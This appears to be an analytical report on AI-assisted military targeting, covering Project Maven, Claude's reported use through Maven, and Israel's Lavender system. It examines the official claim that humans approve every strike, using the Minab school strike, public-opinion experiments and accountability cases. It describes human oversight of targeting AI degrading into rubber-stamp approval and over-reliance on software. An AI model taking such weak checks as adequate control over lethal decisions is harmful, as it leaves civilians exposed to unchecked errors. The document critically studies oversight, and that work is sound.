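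Officials' statements about speed are not all consistent. Stanley wrote that the Pentagon's software had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds". A page later he said that it had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area from weeks to hours. If that step still takes hours, the whole path from nomination to strike cannot take seconds. This supports the possibility that Cooper was referring only to sifting data when he spoke of hours and days becoming seconds.

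Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Project Maven, gave figures that suggest the opposite. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports him as saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. He also said that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people handled 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Whitworth may not have meant the two figures to go together, and a team can outperform a larger staff without checking as carefully. Still, he was presenting a hundredfold cut in staff as an achievement, and those staff might have noticed mistakes.

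Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, gives a lower figure for the system's capacity. According to GZERO Media (2026), she said it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models such as Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Whitworth gave an hourly figure and Manson a daily one, so they were probably measuring different things, and neither counted approvals. Manson also thinks people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check what the system produces. Her judgment is worth taking seriously because she has talked to many of the system's users, but nobody has published a measurement that would confirm it.

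Experts outside the military disagree about what to assume in the meantime. Noah Sylvia of RUSI told Harding that he expected more human involvement from the Americans than the Israelis' 20 seconds. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worried that approval could become a formality because people rely on what the machine tells them. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear, which is the fairest conclusion. The tempo of the strikes is a good reason to ask how many reviewers worked each shift and what share of the targets they had approved before the war, but without those figures it doesn't establish how much oversight there was.

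### A death in Iraq that Central Command could not trace

The February 2024 strikes are a better test than the Iran totals, because American officials made a specific claim about human checking and later had to answer questions about a specific death. Schuyler Moore, the Central Command official who disclosed Maven's role in the strikes, said, "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. She added that it tends to be obvious when something is off.

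Moore said that a person checks the output of every step, while Cooper, two years later, spoke only of the final decision. If Moore was right, someone had looked at each object the software picked out before it became a target.

One of the strikes that night hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. In late 2024 the military found it "more likely than not" that the strikes had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A Pentagon review released in the summer of 2025 accepted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

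When Airwars and the Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

If the command cannot tell whether the software contributed to a strike, finding no indication that it did is very weak evidence that it didn't. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, says they have not so far covered the technology used to choose targets. The investigators in this case may have found no sign of AI because they did not look for it.

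The second answer is also strange in itself. The military said it struck more than 85 targets that night, and Moore gave the same number for the strikes that AI had assisted. Taken literally, her statement means the software helped with all of them. She may have been speaking loosely, and Maven may have scanned the whole area without contributing to every target. Or the spokesperson may have meant only that no file linked this car to Moore's list.

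None of this suggests that a machine ordered the strike, and the command probably knows which officer approved it. But Moore said that a human checks every step that involves AI, and two years later her command could not say which strikes had involved AI. The checks may have happened, but if they left no record, nobody can now confirm that, including the people who vouched for them. Better records are feasible. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. If that label stayed with the intelligence into the strike file, investigators could determine in minutes whether a strike had involved AI.

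More is known about Maven's part in an earlier attack, during the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on Manson's book. While most American cameras were trained on al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat lost an arm, and the two friends with him died. He said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim.

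If the book is right, software nominated the target and a human made the final decision, as officials say. The commander was in the middle of a raid and had reason to fear an unexplained vehicle. Nothing has been made public about what he knew of the people in it, except that the software had found them.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of the software could argue that it produces better results even if review has become quicker. Shabibi tried to test this for Airwars, in partnership with The Intercept, using the monitoring group's records of American strikes in Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017, according to Manson, so Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

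Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in the period before Maven and 153 in the period after it. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

More frequent bombing accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of about 0.4 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. A higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the share of harmful strikes could easily be chance, because one in seven of 64 is only about nine strikes.

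A before-and-after comparison also picks up everything else that changed. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without any software. The rules changed before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules.

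The counts depend on local reports and on identifying whose aircraft was responsible. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* argues that Airwars has probably attributed too many strikes to the United States. Its examples come from later years, when more countries were flying armed drones in Somalia. The military's own figures aren't neutral. The Intercept (2020) reported that under the relaxed standards, the military might count more of the civilians it killed as combatants.

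Shabibi acknowledges that the main gap in the evidence is the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes Maven assisted. He calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm across enough cases to draw conclusions. He correctly finds no evidence that AI reduced harm, though the same data do not show that AI increased it either. A proper test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, and only the Pentagon could run it.

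The looser rules in Somalia matter more to the claim of human approval than the software does. A human presumably approved the strikes both before and after the rules were loosened, but afterward a more junior person could approve them, under a lower standard.

### Which reading the evidence supports

All of this evidence supports the weakest reading of the claim, that a person authorised the strike. Even the Israeli officers who called themselves a rubber stamp described people giving approval. Critics who suggest that machines in Gaza or Iran chose and killed people without anyone's authorisation go beyond what the sources reported.

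Official claims of human approval can also be read to mean that a person examined the evidence. The testimony seriously undermines that reading for junior suspects in Gaza early in the war. The officers did not look at the intelligence behind a name, and they said the army had told them they didn't have to. The Economist's *AI and Gaza* cites a 2016 warning by two weapons researchers, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, that pressing a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control. Checking that a voice is male comes close to what they described. The sources did not say the same about senior commanders, and one thought those targets were worth an officer's time. For American strikes, it is unproven that a person examined the evidence. Moore asserted it and the Iran totals don't refute it, but Central Command could not support it in the one case where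 journalists asked.

There is less evidence on whether reviewers are free to refuse a strike, and it is more mixed. The Israeli officers said they had to treat Lavender's selections essentially as orders, and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. But B. complained that when the limit on civilian deaths was five, his unit often could not attack a man whose whole family was at home, so the number of bystanders did stop some strikes. Adding targets was much easier. Another officer said he once put about 1,200 people into the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and only later thought of it as a serious decision. Nothing comparable is known about American reviewers.

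Review times and strike totals cannot show whether a named person will answer for the result. The al-Rawi case shows how an inquiry can fail at the first step. His family received a letter of condolence, signed by the Air Force's chief of staff, that did not explain how the strike had come about.

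## How the claim affects public support and blame

Officials who promise that a human approves every strike presumably expect this to reassure people. Critics think the promise does reassure people and also directs blame at the approver when a strike goes wrong. Researchers could test both assumptions by showing the official statement to some people and not others, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Researchers have studied related questions, such as which military uses of AI people accept, what would change their minds, and whom they blame for a mistake.

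### Nine countries, six uses of AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest survey. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Most respondents presumably answered before the war with Iran began, and all answered before Admiral Cooper's video.

Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The table shows the average ratings for the other three.

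| Country | Identifying targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
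| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The autonomous lethal system ranked last of the six in every country. Average support across the nine countries fell by only about 0.1 points between the first and second columns, and by another 0.4 between the second and third. Automation mattered less when nobody was being killed. In China, Italy, Spain and Taiwan, people rated the jamming drones, which the researchers class as autonomous, slightly higher than the evacuation advice.

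The paper gives the midpoint of the scale as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The mistake matters only for the British rating of the autonomous system, which was 3.89. That is above 3.5 but slightly below 4, and the gap from 4 could be sampling error. In the other eight countries, the average respondent leaned towards accepting even this system.

The second column is the bigger problem for judging the claim of human approval. The researchers label this use "human-in-the-loop", but respondents read only that AI systems "make suggestions for attack options based on real-time data during ongoing combat." Some probably assumed that an officer would choose among the suggestions, while others may have imagined troops acting on whatever the software proposed. The survey therefore can't show how much support depends on a person approving the strike. The last two columns also differ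 in more than whether a human is involved, because one describes making suggestions and the other describes destroying people. But respondents read that the autonomous weapon was a "defence system", which probably made it sound more acceptable than one that hunts for targets.

Still, people in all nine countries leaned towards accepting AI that identifies targets for air strikes, even though the question didn't say that a human would approve them. They may assume that a person decides, in which case the official claim only repeats what they already believe, or they may not care very much. Either way, people seem to broadly accept targeting software without the claim, at least if they have not yet heard about a strike that went wrong.

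Respondents also rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. National averages ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. The belief officials appeal to is therefore widespread, but people do not seem to hold it very firmly, since most of the same national samples leaned towards accepting a weapon that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

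Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes predicted support across the six uses. Belief in the general benefits of AI was by far the best predictor, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support for the six uses overall, though it predicted lower support for the autonomous weapon. These are correlations, but they suggest that an official who talks about human control is addressing a concern that people have mostly about autonomous weapons and less often about software like Maven.

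The averages may be somewhat too high, because people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of the six uses. Respondents could say they were unable to assess a use, and 28.5% of the French sample and 6.6% of the Chinese sample did so for all six. The survey also shows least about the undecided, who may be the people an official could most easily persuade.

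### Error rates and promises of accountability

About 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons in earlier cross-national Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?*. To test how firm this opposition is, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 American adults in June 2022 to imagine a UN-backed mission against an insurgent camp in Nigeria. Participants said whether they would prefer the commander to send a drone whose pilot chose the target or one that chose the target itself.

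Among people told nothing about mistakes, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were roughly twice as high in a second group, who read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. In a third group, who read that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make this mistake, the odds were about ten times those in the second. Applied to the initial 7%, these ratios imply that about 13% chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal and about 60% when it was slightly safer. Making it much safer added little more support, so a substantial minority still wanted a pilot even if that meant more mistakes.

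This fits a distinction that Jungherr and colleagues take from *Morally opposed?* (2026), by Horowitz and Maxey. Some opponents of autonomous weapons think it is wrong to remove people from decisions about life and death. Others would drop their objection if the weapons performed well. A promise of human approval is most relevant to the first group, while evidence of fewer errors should persuade the second. In the Nigerian scenario, the second group looks larger.

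The two groups overlap, however. Many people want a human to decide because they expect a human to make fewer mistakes. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked 300 other Americans to guess the risk of hitting the wrong people, the average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Participants who preferred the piloted drone often said that a person would be better at telling civilians from fighters. An official who says that humans make the final decision may therefore also persuade people that the strikes are accurate, without giving any figures.

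The 2022 experiment also came closest to testing an official promise. One group learned that the two drones were equally risky. Another learned this and also that officers in the chain of command were responsible for minimising the risk and "would be held accountable" if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. The extra sentence did not significantly increase the preference for the autonomous drone.

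Promises of accountability may still affect public support. Participants had to choose between two drones, and the officers would answer for the strike whichever one the commander used, so the promise could have made people more comfortable with the whole operation without changing their choice. Rosendorf and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that people already assumed someone would be accountable. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

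A later experiment extended the work on errors to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and that whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

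Americans also care about civilian deaths when AI isn't part of the choice. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 to compare military strikes that varied in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. Casualties had the largest effect on support. But people also liked cyber attacks most and nuclear weapons least, and sometimes preferred a favoured weapon even when it would kill more people or work less well.

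This second finding suggests how the claim of human approval could influence people who know nothing about targeting. If they sort weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds, an official who says that "humans decide" may lead them to group Maven with radars and maps instead of killer robots. Allison and colleagues did not include AI among the weapons they studied, so this is a guess.

The best evidence that people respond to who approves a strike comes from a study of ordinary drones. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) surveyed 555 Americans in March 2021 about a fictional country whose drone killed a terrorist and one civilian. Some read that the country let its allies approve its strikes, others that it preferred to strike without consulting anyone. The country also had either a small drone fleet for use against terrorists on the battlefield or the world's largest fleet,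 with drones central to its national strategy.

Participants rated the strike's legitimacy at an average of 6.2 on a scale of 1 to 10. Allied approval raised ratings of battlefield strikes by nearly a point, compared with strikes the country approved alone. Participants rated strikes by the country with the global fleet about as low with allied approval as without it. They also held the country nearly half a point more responsible for the civilian's death when it acted alone, though this result was statistically weaker.

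A sentence about who approves strikes can therefore make the same strike look more legitimate and slightly reduce the blame on the state. This only partly supports the assumption that officials and critics share. Allies who can refuse a strike are an outside check, whereas officials who claim human approval usually mean approval by one of their own officers. The participants also read about the approval as a fact, and might have been more sceptical if a spokesman had announced it.

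The study overstates the effect on blame when it concludes that the public can absolve such countries of "any moral culpability". People who read about battlefield strikes with allied approval still blamed the country, about as much as a control group that had read nothing about approval or fleets. With only about 110 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

### Who gets the blame

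Most of these studies measure whether people support a weapon or a strike. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, also asked whom people blame. They ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public, varying how much of the work a human or a machine did. The more autonomous the machine, the less people blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians, and the less personal trust they had in the operator. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

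The last result seems to conflict with the survey in which Americans guessed that an autonomous drone would make far more mistakes. The results may differ because Rosendorf and colleagues had each person judge both drones, which draws attention to the contrast between them. Either way, adding a human to the process may not convince people that it is accurate.

The public trusts a human operator more when the operator appears to be in charge, but also blames the operator more when civilians die. People outside the military can't easily tell real control from nominal approval. Much of what they know about operators' control comes from official statements, and "humans will always make final decisions" suggests that operators have considerable control. The claim may therefore increase the blame that operators face, although Zwald and colleagues varied the amount of automation and not what officials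 said about it.

Critics who call the approver a moral crumple zone predict that when a human approves a strike, people will blame the operator more and the government less. But blame has no fixed total, so one can rise without the other falling. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, people give the operator 3 and the government 7 after an autonomous weapon kills civilians, and give the operator 6 after an identical strike with a human in the loop. If they still give the government 7, they have blamed the operator more without excusing the government. If they give it 4, the operator has absorbed blame that would otherwise have reached the government. Zwald and colleagues measured blame for the operator, but testing the critics' prediction requires measuring blame for the government.

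Experiments on civilian AI offer some hints about the second number. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people judged a human user and an AI system, and sometimes also the system's developer. Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings of the user, significantly in one version and less in another, but barely affected those of the AI. This suggests that the people in a story share blame mainly with one another. If the same holds for military strikes, listeners may blame a commander more when officials mention only that commander than when they also mention Palantir, or the general who lowered the threshold for nominating targets.

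People can hold an institution responsible when they know what it did. In the medical scenarios of *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed the developer more if the system discriminated between patients or if a patient died. They assigned the most responsibility for what should happen in future to the system's user, with an average rating of 4.93, but the developer was close at 4.33, and the AI itself was rated 3.27. Participants blamed the developer for design faults because they had read about them. After an air strike, the public usually learns that a building was hit and that an officer approved the strike, but learns about the software's faults much later, if ever.

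People can also blame the machine. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that people assigned as much blame and liability to an AI as to a human for bail decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes an earlier experiment based on publicised AI failures. When the failure involved a moral violation, participants judged the AI to be more in the wrong, but not the organisation, programmers or users behind it. If people judged military strikes the same way, a government might protect itself better by blaming the software than by insisting that a human decides.

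That helps the claim's defenders, who say it stops commanders from blaming the machine. But the civilian results are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also describes one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. People also judge a war differently from a car crash. They may be lenient towards their own country's soldiers and care less about foreign victims, and they have views about whether the war should be happening.

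The claim could even backfire on the government. Allison and colleagues cite research showing that Americans tend to believe strikes with heavy civilian casualties were intentional. If the government has insisted that a person chose every target, it may find it harder to convince them that it hit a school by accident.

### An experiment on the statement itself

To find out what the claim does, researchers would need to keep the strike the same and change only what officials say about it. They could tell 3,200 people about an invented campaign in which software proposes targets, then divide them into four groups of 800. Each group would read a different press statement:

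1. The software helps staff sort intelligence faster.
2. The software helps staff sort intelligence faster, and humans always make the final decision.
3. The same as the second, with a promise that an officer checks each target against a source the software did not use.
4. The same as the second, with a promise that a named commander will answer to an independent inquiry if a strike kills civilians.

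Everyone would then say how much they supported the campaign. If the second group was more supportive than the first, the basic claim would have reassured people. The third and fourth groups would show whether people value a commitment to examine the evidence, or to answer for the result, more than the basic claim.

Next, all participants would learn that a strike had killed 14 people in a shelter. Half of each group would read that the approving officer had spent 20 seconds on the file, and the other half would read 20 minutes. Participants would rate how much they blamed the analyst, the officer, the general who set the daily number of targets, the government and the software company. Each would have a separate scale, because if participants had to divide 100 points, blaming the officer more would mean blaming the others less, which would build the crumple zone into the results. Participants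 would also say whether they wanted a public inquiry.

If Elish is right, people who had read the claim would blame the officer more and the general, government and company less, even when the officer had only 20 seconds. Defenders of the claim might expect those people to support an inquiry more strongly, because they had heard that somebody was in charge. If the claim is a promise that others can enforce, participants in the third group who learn about the 20 seconds should be the angriest. They heard that an officer would check each target against another source, and would have good reason to doubt that anyone did. If they blamed the government no more than the first group did, then a government loses little public support by breaking such a promise, and its opponents would need courts or legislation to enforce it.

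With 400 people in each combination, and ratings that typically differ from the average by about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a half-point difference between two combinations. A smaller effect would probably have little political importance, though hearing the claim repeatedly over a long war might have a larger effect than reading it once.

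Researchers could first run a cheaper survey that shows people Cooper's sentence and asks what they think it promises: that somebody authorised the strike, that somebody examined the evidence, that somebody could have refused, or that somebody will answer for a mistake. If most people chose only the first, the claim would mislead few of them, however little the approver did. If most chose all four, they would be crediting officials with three promises that Cooper's sentence does not make. The survey should include Israelis, whose army has made the most detailed version of the claim but who were not among the nine publics that Jungherr and colleagues studied.

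## Who has answered for wrongful strikes

The three views of the claim of human approval lead to different predictions about what happens after a strike kills the wrong people. If the claim is true and someone really is answerable, somebody will explain the strike, and any punishment will reach the level of command that decided on it. If the claim protects institutions, the army will punish only junior people or nobody will answer. If it is a promise others can enforce, officials will wait to explain themselves until they are asked by a newspaper, ally or legislature that has evidence and some power over them.

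The American strike on the school in Minab is the most important test so far. Forces under Central Command fired the missiles. Central Command's staff were using AI to help find targets, and its commander promised 11 days after the strike that humans would always make the final decisions.

### The dead at Minab

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026. The number of missiles is still unclear. Just Security describes three strikes, while Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two missiles. According to an AP reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), nobody had established the number or a complete list of the dead by July.

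Published death tolls range from about 155 to more than 180. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the toll at 165 or more. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which some outlets report as the total and others as the number of children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds 14 teachers to the 168 children, for a total of 182.

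The most detailed count comes from Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, who lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. He works for a government with an interest in the case, but he probably did not inflate his total, because it is lower than earlier official ones. A UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to the strike on the school and another in the city of Lamerd, where it counted 22. That leaves 156 for Minab, though the mission may have relied on the prosecutor's count. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, also mentions that independent investigators counted 157. Most reports call the building a girls' school, but Taheri's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.

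### An old label and an ignored warning

The preliminary American inquiry blamed a Defense Intelligence Agency label that still classed the school building as part of a naval base. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, that tool had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. An image from December 2025 showed what looked like people playing in the school yard.

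So at least one American analyst had seen that something was wrong almost seven years before the strike. That makes it hard for a commander to plead ignorance, because his own side had the information on another computer.

In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that the military's target databases had carried warnings that information on Iranian targets was badly out of date and that staff had to check it again before use. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, for what two of the sources called "expediency". *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of the report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, names the two databases as MARS and the older MIDB. It adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts used the time they had to update the entries on missile launchers,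 aircraft and other mobile threats. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for the school, were not updated.

Harici, also summarising CNN, says that a target could be added to the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If that is right, the claim of human approval was true at Minab, but the approval did not protect the children. The database displayed a correct warning, and a person with authority overrode it. If Harici is right, the Pentagon should also be able to find out which officer approved the entry and whether the warning was on the screen at the time.

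CNN's sources are anonymous and may not be neutral. The leaks in March pointed to an intelligence agency's bad label, while those in July pointed to commanders who had used the label after a warning. An intelligence officer would have good reason to prefer the second version, but both could be true.

The commanders may also have had good reason to put mobile launchers, which can kill American troops within hours, ahead of a naval base, which doesn't move. And when a great many targets carry the same warning, people soon learn little from it about any particular one. But the United States chose the day the war began. If 1,000 targets for the first day had each needed a 20-minute look at a recent satellite image, 30 analysts could have done the work, about 333 hours, in one 12-hour shift. The real task was surely messier, but a delay of a few days would have allowed a lot of checking, and only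 very senior people could have ordered one.

### What is known about AI's part

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) state in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System during the campaign. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but according to Defense One, Claude helps people operate Maven and does not recommend targets directly. The Decoder's figure is also close to the number of targets US forces hit in the first 24 hours, so somebody may have confused the two. Even if the figure is correct, it does not show whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target.

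Officials who spoke to reporters in March thought AI was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officials have since put most of the blame on people too. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports their view that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, said that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up the same kind of error if it only copies what staff already do.

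According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and "an overreliance on AI". Crust News is a partisan outlet retelling Bloomberg's story, but O'Connor also mentions reports that cite US officials on over-reliance.

The claims that "humans, not AI, were to blame" and that "the military relied too much on AI" are compatible, because relying too much on software is a mistake people make. The second claim leaves out which people made it and what they relied on the software to do. Perhaps Maven drew on the old DIA entry and presented the building as a target, and an analyst assumed that the entry was current. In that case, the analyst would bear some responsibility if they had skipped a check. Or perhaps planners already had the building on a list, and officers approved it quickly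 because they thought the software would have caught anything out of date. An investigator would then want to know who had told the officers that the software made such checks, or who had cut the staff who used to do them.

ProPublica reported in March that about 90% of the Pentagon's programme for preventing civilian harm was gone, according to former personnel. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the command refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Human Rights Watch described the checks that had improved targeting in recent years, including the use of several intelligence sources and advice on the civilian surroundings of a target. The staff cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because the bad label also survived the years when the programme was fully staffed. But senior civilians decided to make those cuts, and a finding that focused on one analyst's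 failure to update an entry would leave out that decision.

### An investigation without a published result

The US military assesses a strike in up to three stages. The first two check whether it hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. Commanders had not ordered the third by early July, though analysts almost always carry it out soon after a noteworthy strike.

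The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. An official told reporters that it would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike. This is close to what Boothby recommends, an inquiry by people who had no part in the events. According to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Two months is quick for a complicated case, and the long delay came only after the report went to Central Command, the organisation under investigation.

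CNN's sources and a US official explain the delay differently. The sources said Central Command had "locked down" the material, including interviews that might have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid the same mistake, so that only a few officers could read it. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time because the case needed someone with no connection to the agencies involved. The official also said the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

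The official's account is plausible, since the label was at least a decade old. It is also consistent with dispersed blame, in which many layers are involved and nobody in particular is at fault. The DIA may not have been free to review the strike candidly, either. In 2025 its third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undercut President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The White House and Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One source told CNN that senior leaders did not want a repeat.

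What officials said in public changed from month to month:

| Date in 2026 | What officials said or did |
|---|---|
| Early March | Trump says that, in his opinion, Iran hit the school. |
| 19 May | Admiral Cooper tells lawmakers that the investigation is "coming to an end". He concedes that it had linked the strike to an American missile and promises to publish the findings. |
| June | Reporters ask Trump whether he will hold anyone accountable. He answers, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty." |
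| Early July | Trump says he doesn't think "there can be a conclusive report", though he accepts that old intelligence or an American mistake is possible. |
| September | The State Department rejects the UN mission's report as not credible. |
| October | Hegseth's advisers tell staff to keep the report closed until after the midterm elections on 3 November. |

Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports Cooper's estimate, and Shalev and Crust News describe the rest of his remarks. His concession comes closest to an official admission, but he did not say that his forces had killed the children or explain why they had aimed at the building. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* gives Trump's answer in June and reports that the Pentagon might classify the findings.

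The UN mission published its own conclusions in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks on the school and in Lamerd (The New Indian Express, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). Central Command denies the Lamerd strike. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission as saying that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" when it targeted the school. The mission thought the failure to identify the building went "beyond mere negligence".

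The mission concluded that American forces aimed at the school building and were reckless about what it was. It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. Anzalone's summary, that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", could be misread as saying that the forces knew it was a school. Lawyers disagree over whether recklessness is enough for a conviction, and the mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is much lower than the standard of proof at a trial. The mission also had to reach its conclusions without the Pentagon's records, because Washington didn't reply to its three letters. It can publish findings, but it cannot discipline an officer or compel anyone to reply.

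On 26 November, after the midterms and 271 days after the strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, even though senators had written to ask for the report and one House Republican had filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth. The department had not announced that it had disciplined anyone or paid the families. Central Command may have privately reprimanded someone, but the public would know no more about the strike.

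So far, therefore, nobody appears to have answered for the Minab strike. That could change when the Pentagon publishes the report. A useful report would identify, at least by post, who approved the entry, who decided to bypass the warnings and who set the number of targets. If it identified only the analysts who failed to update the label, critics could say those analysts were scapegoats.

### Kunduz, October 2015

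In three earlier cases, nobody disputed that people had approved the strike, and AI was not the reported cause. These cases show how armed forces responded to wrongful strikes when the role of software was not in dispute.

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off early to help troops in trouble, so the crew had missed its normal briefing and did not have the list of protected sites on board. The coordinates the crew received led to an open field, and the crew chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description.

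MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American forces days before. About a minute before firing, the crew passed the location of its target to headquarters, which had the list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed that the location was on it. MSF staff telephoned American officers during the attack but could not get it stopped in time.

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, told senators three days later that his forces had hit the hospital by mistake and that Americans had made the decision to strike. President Obama apologised to MSF. In April 2016 Central Command published a report with the names blacked out. It concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. General Votel, who by then led Central Command, said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

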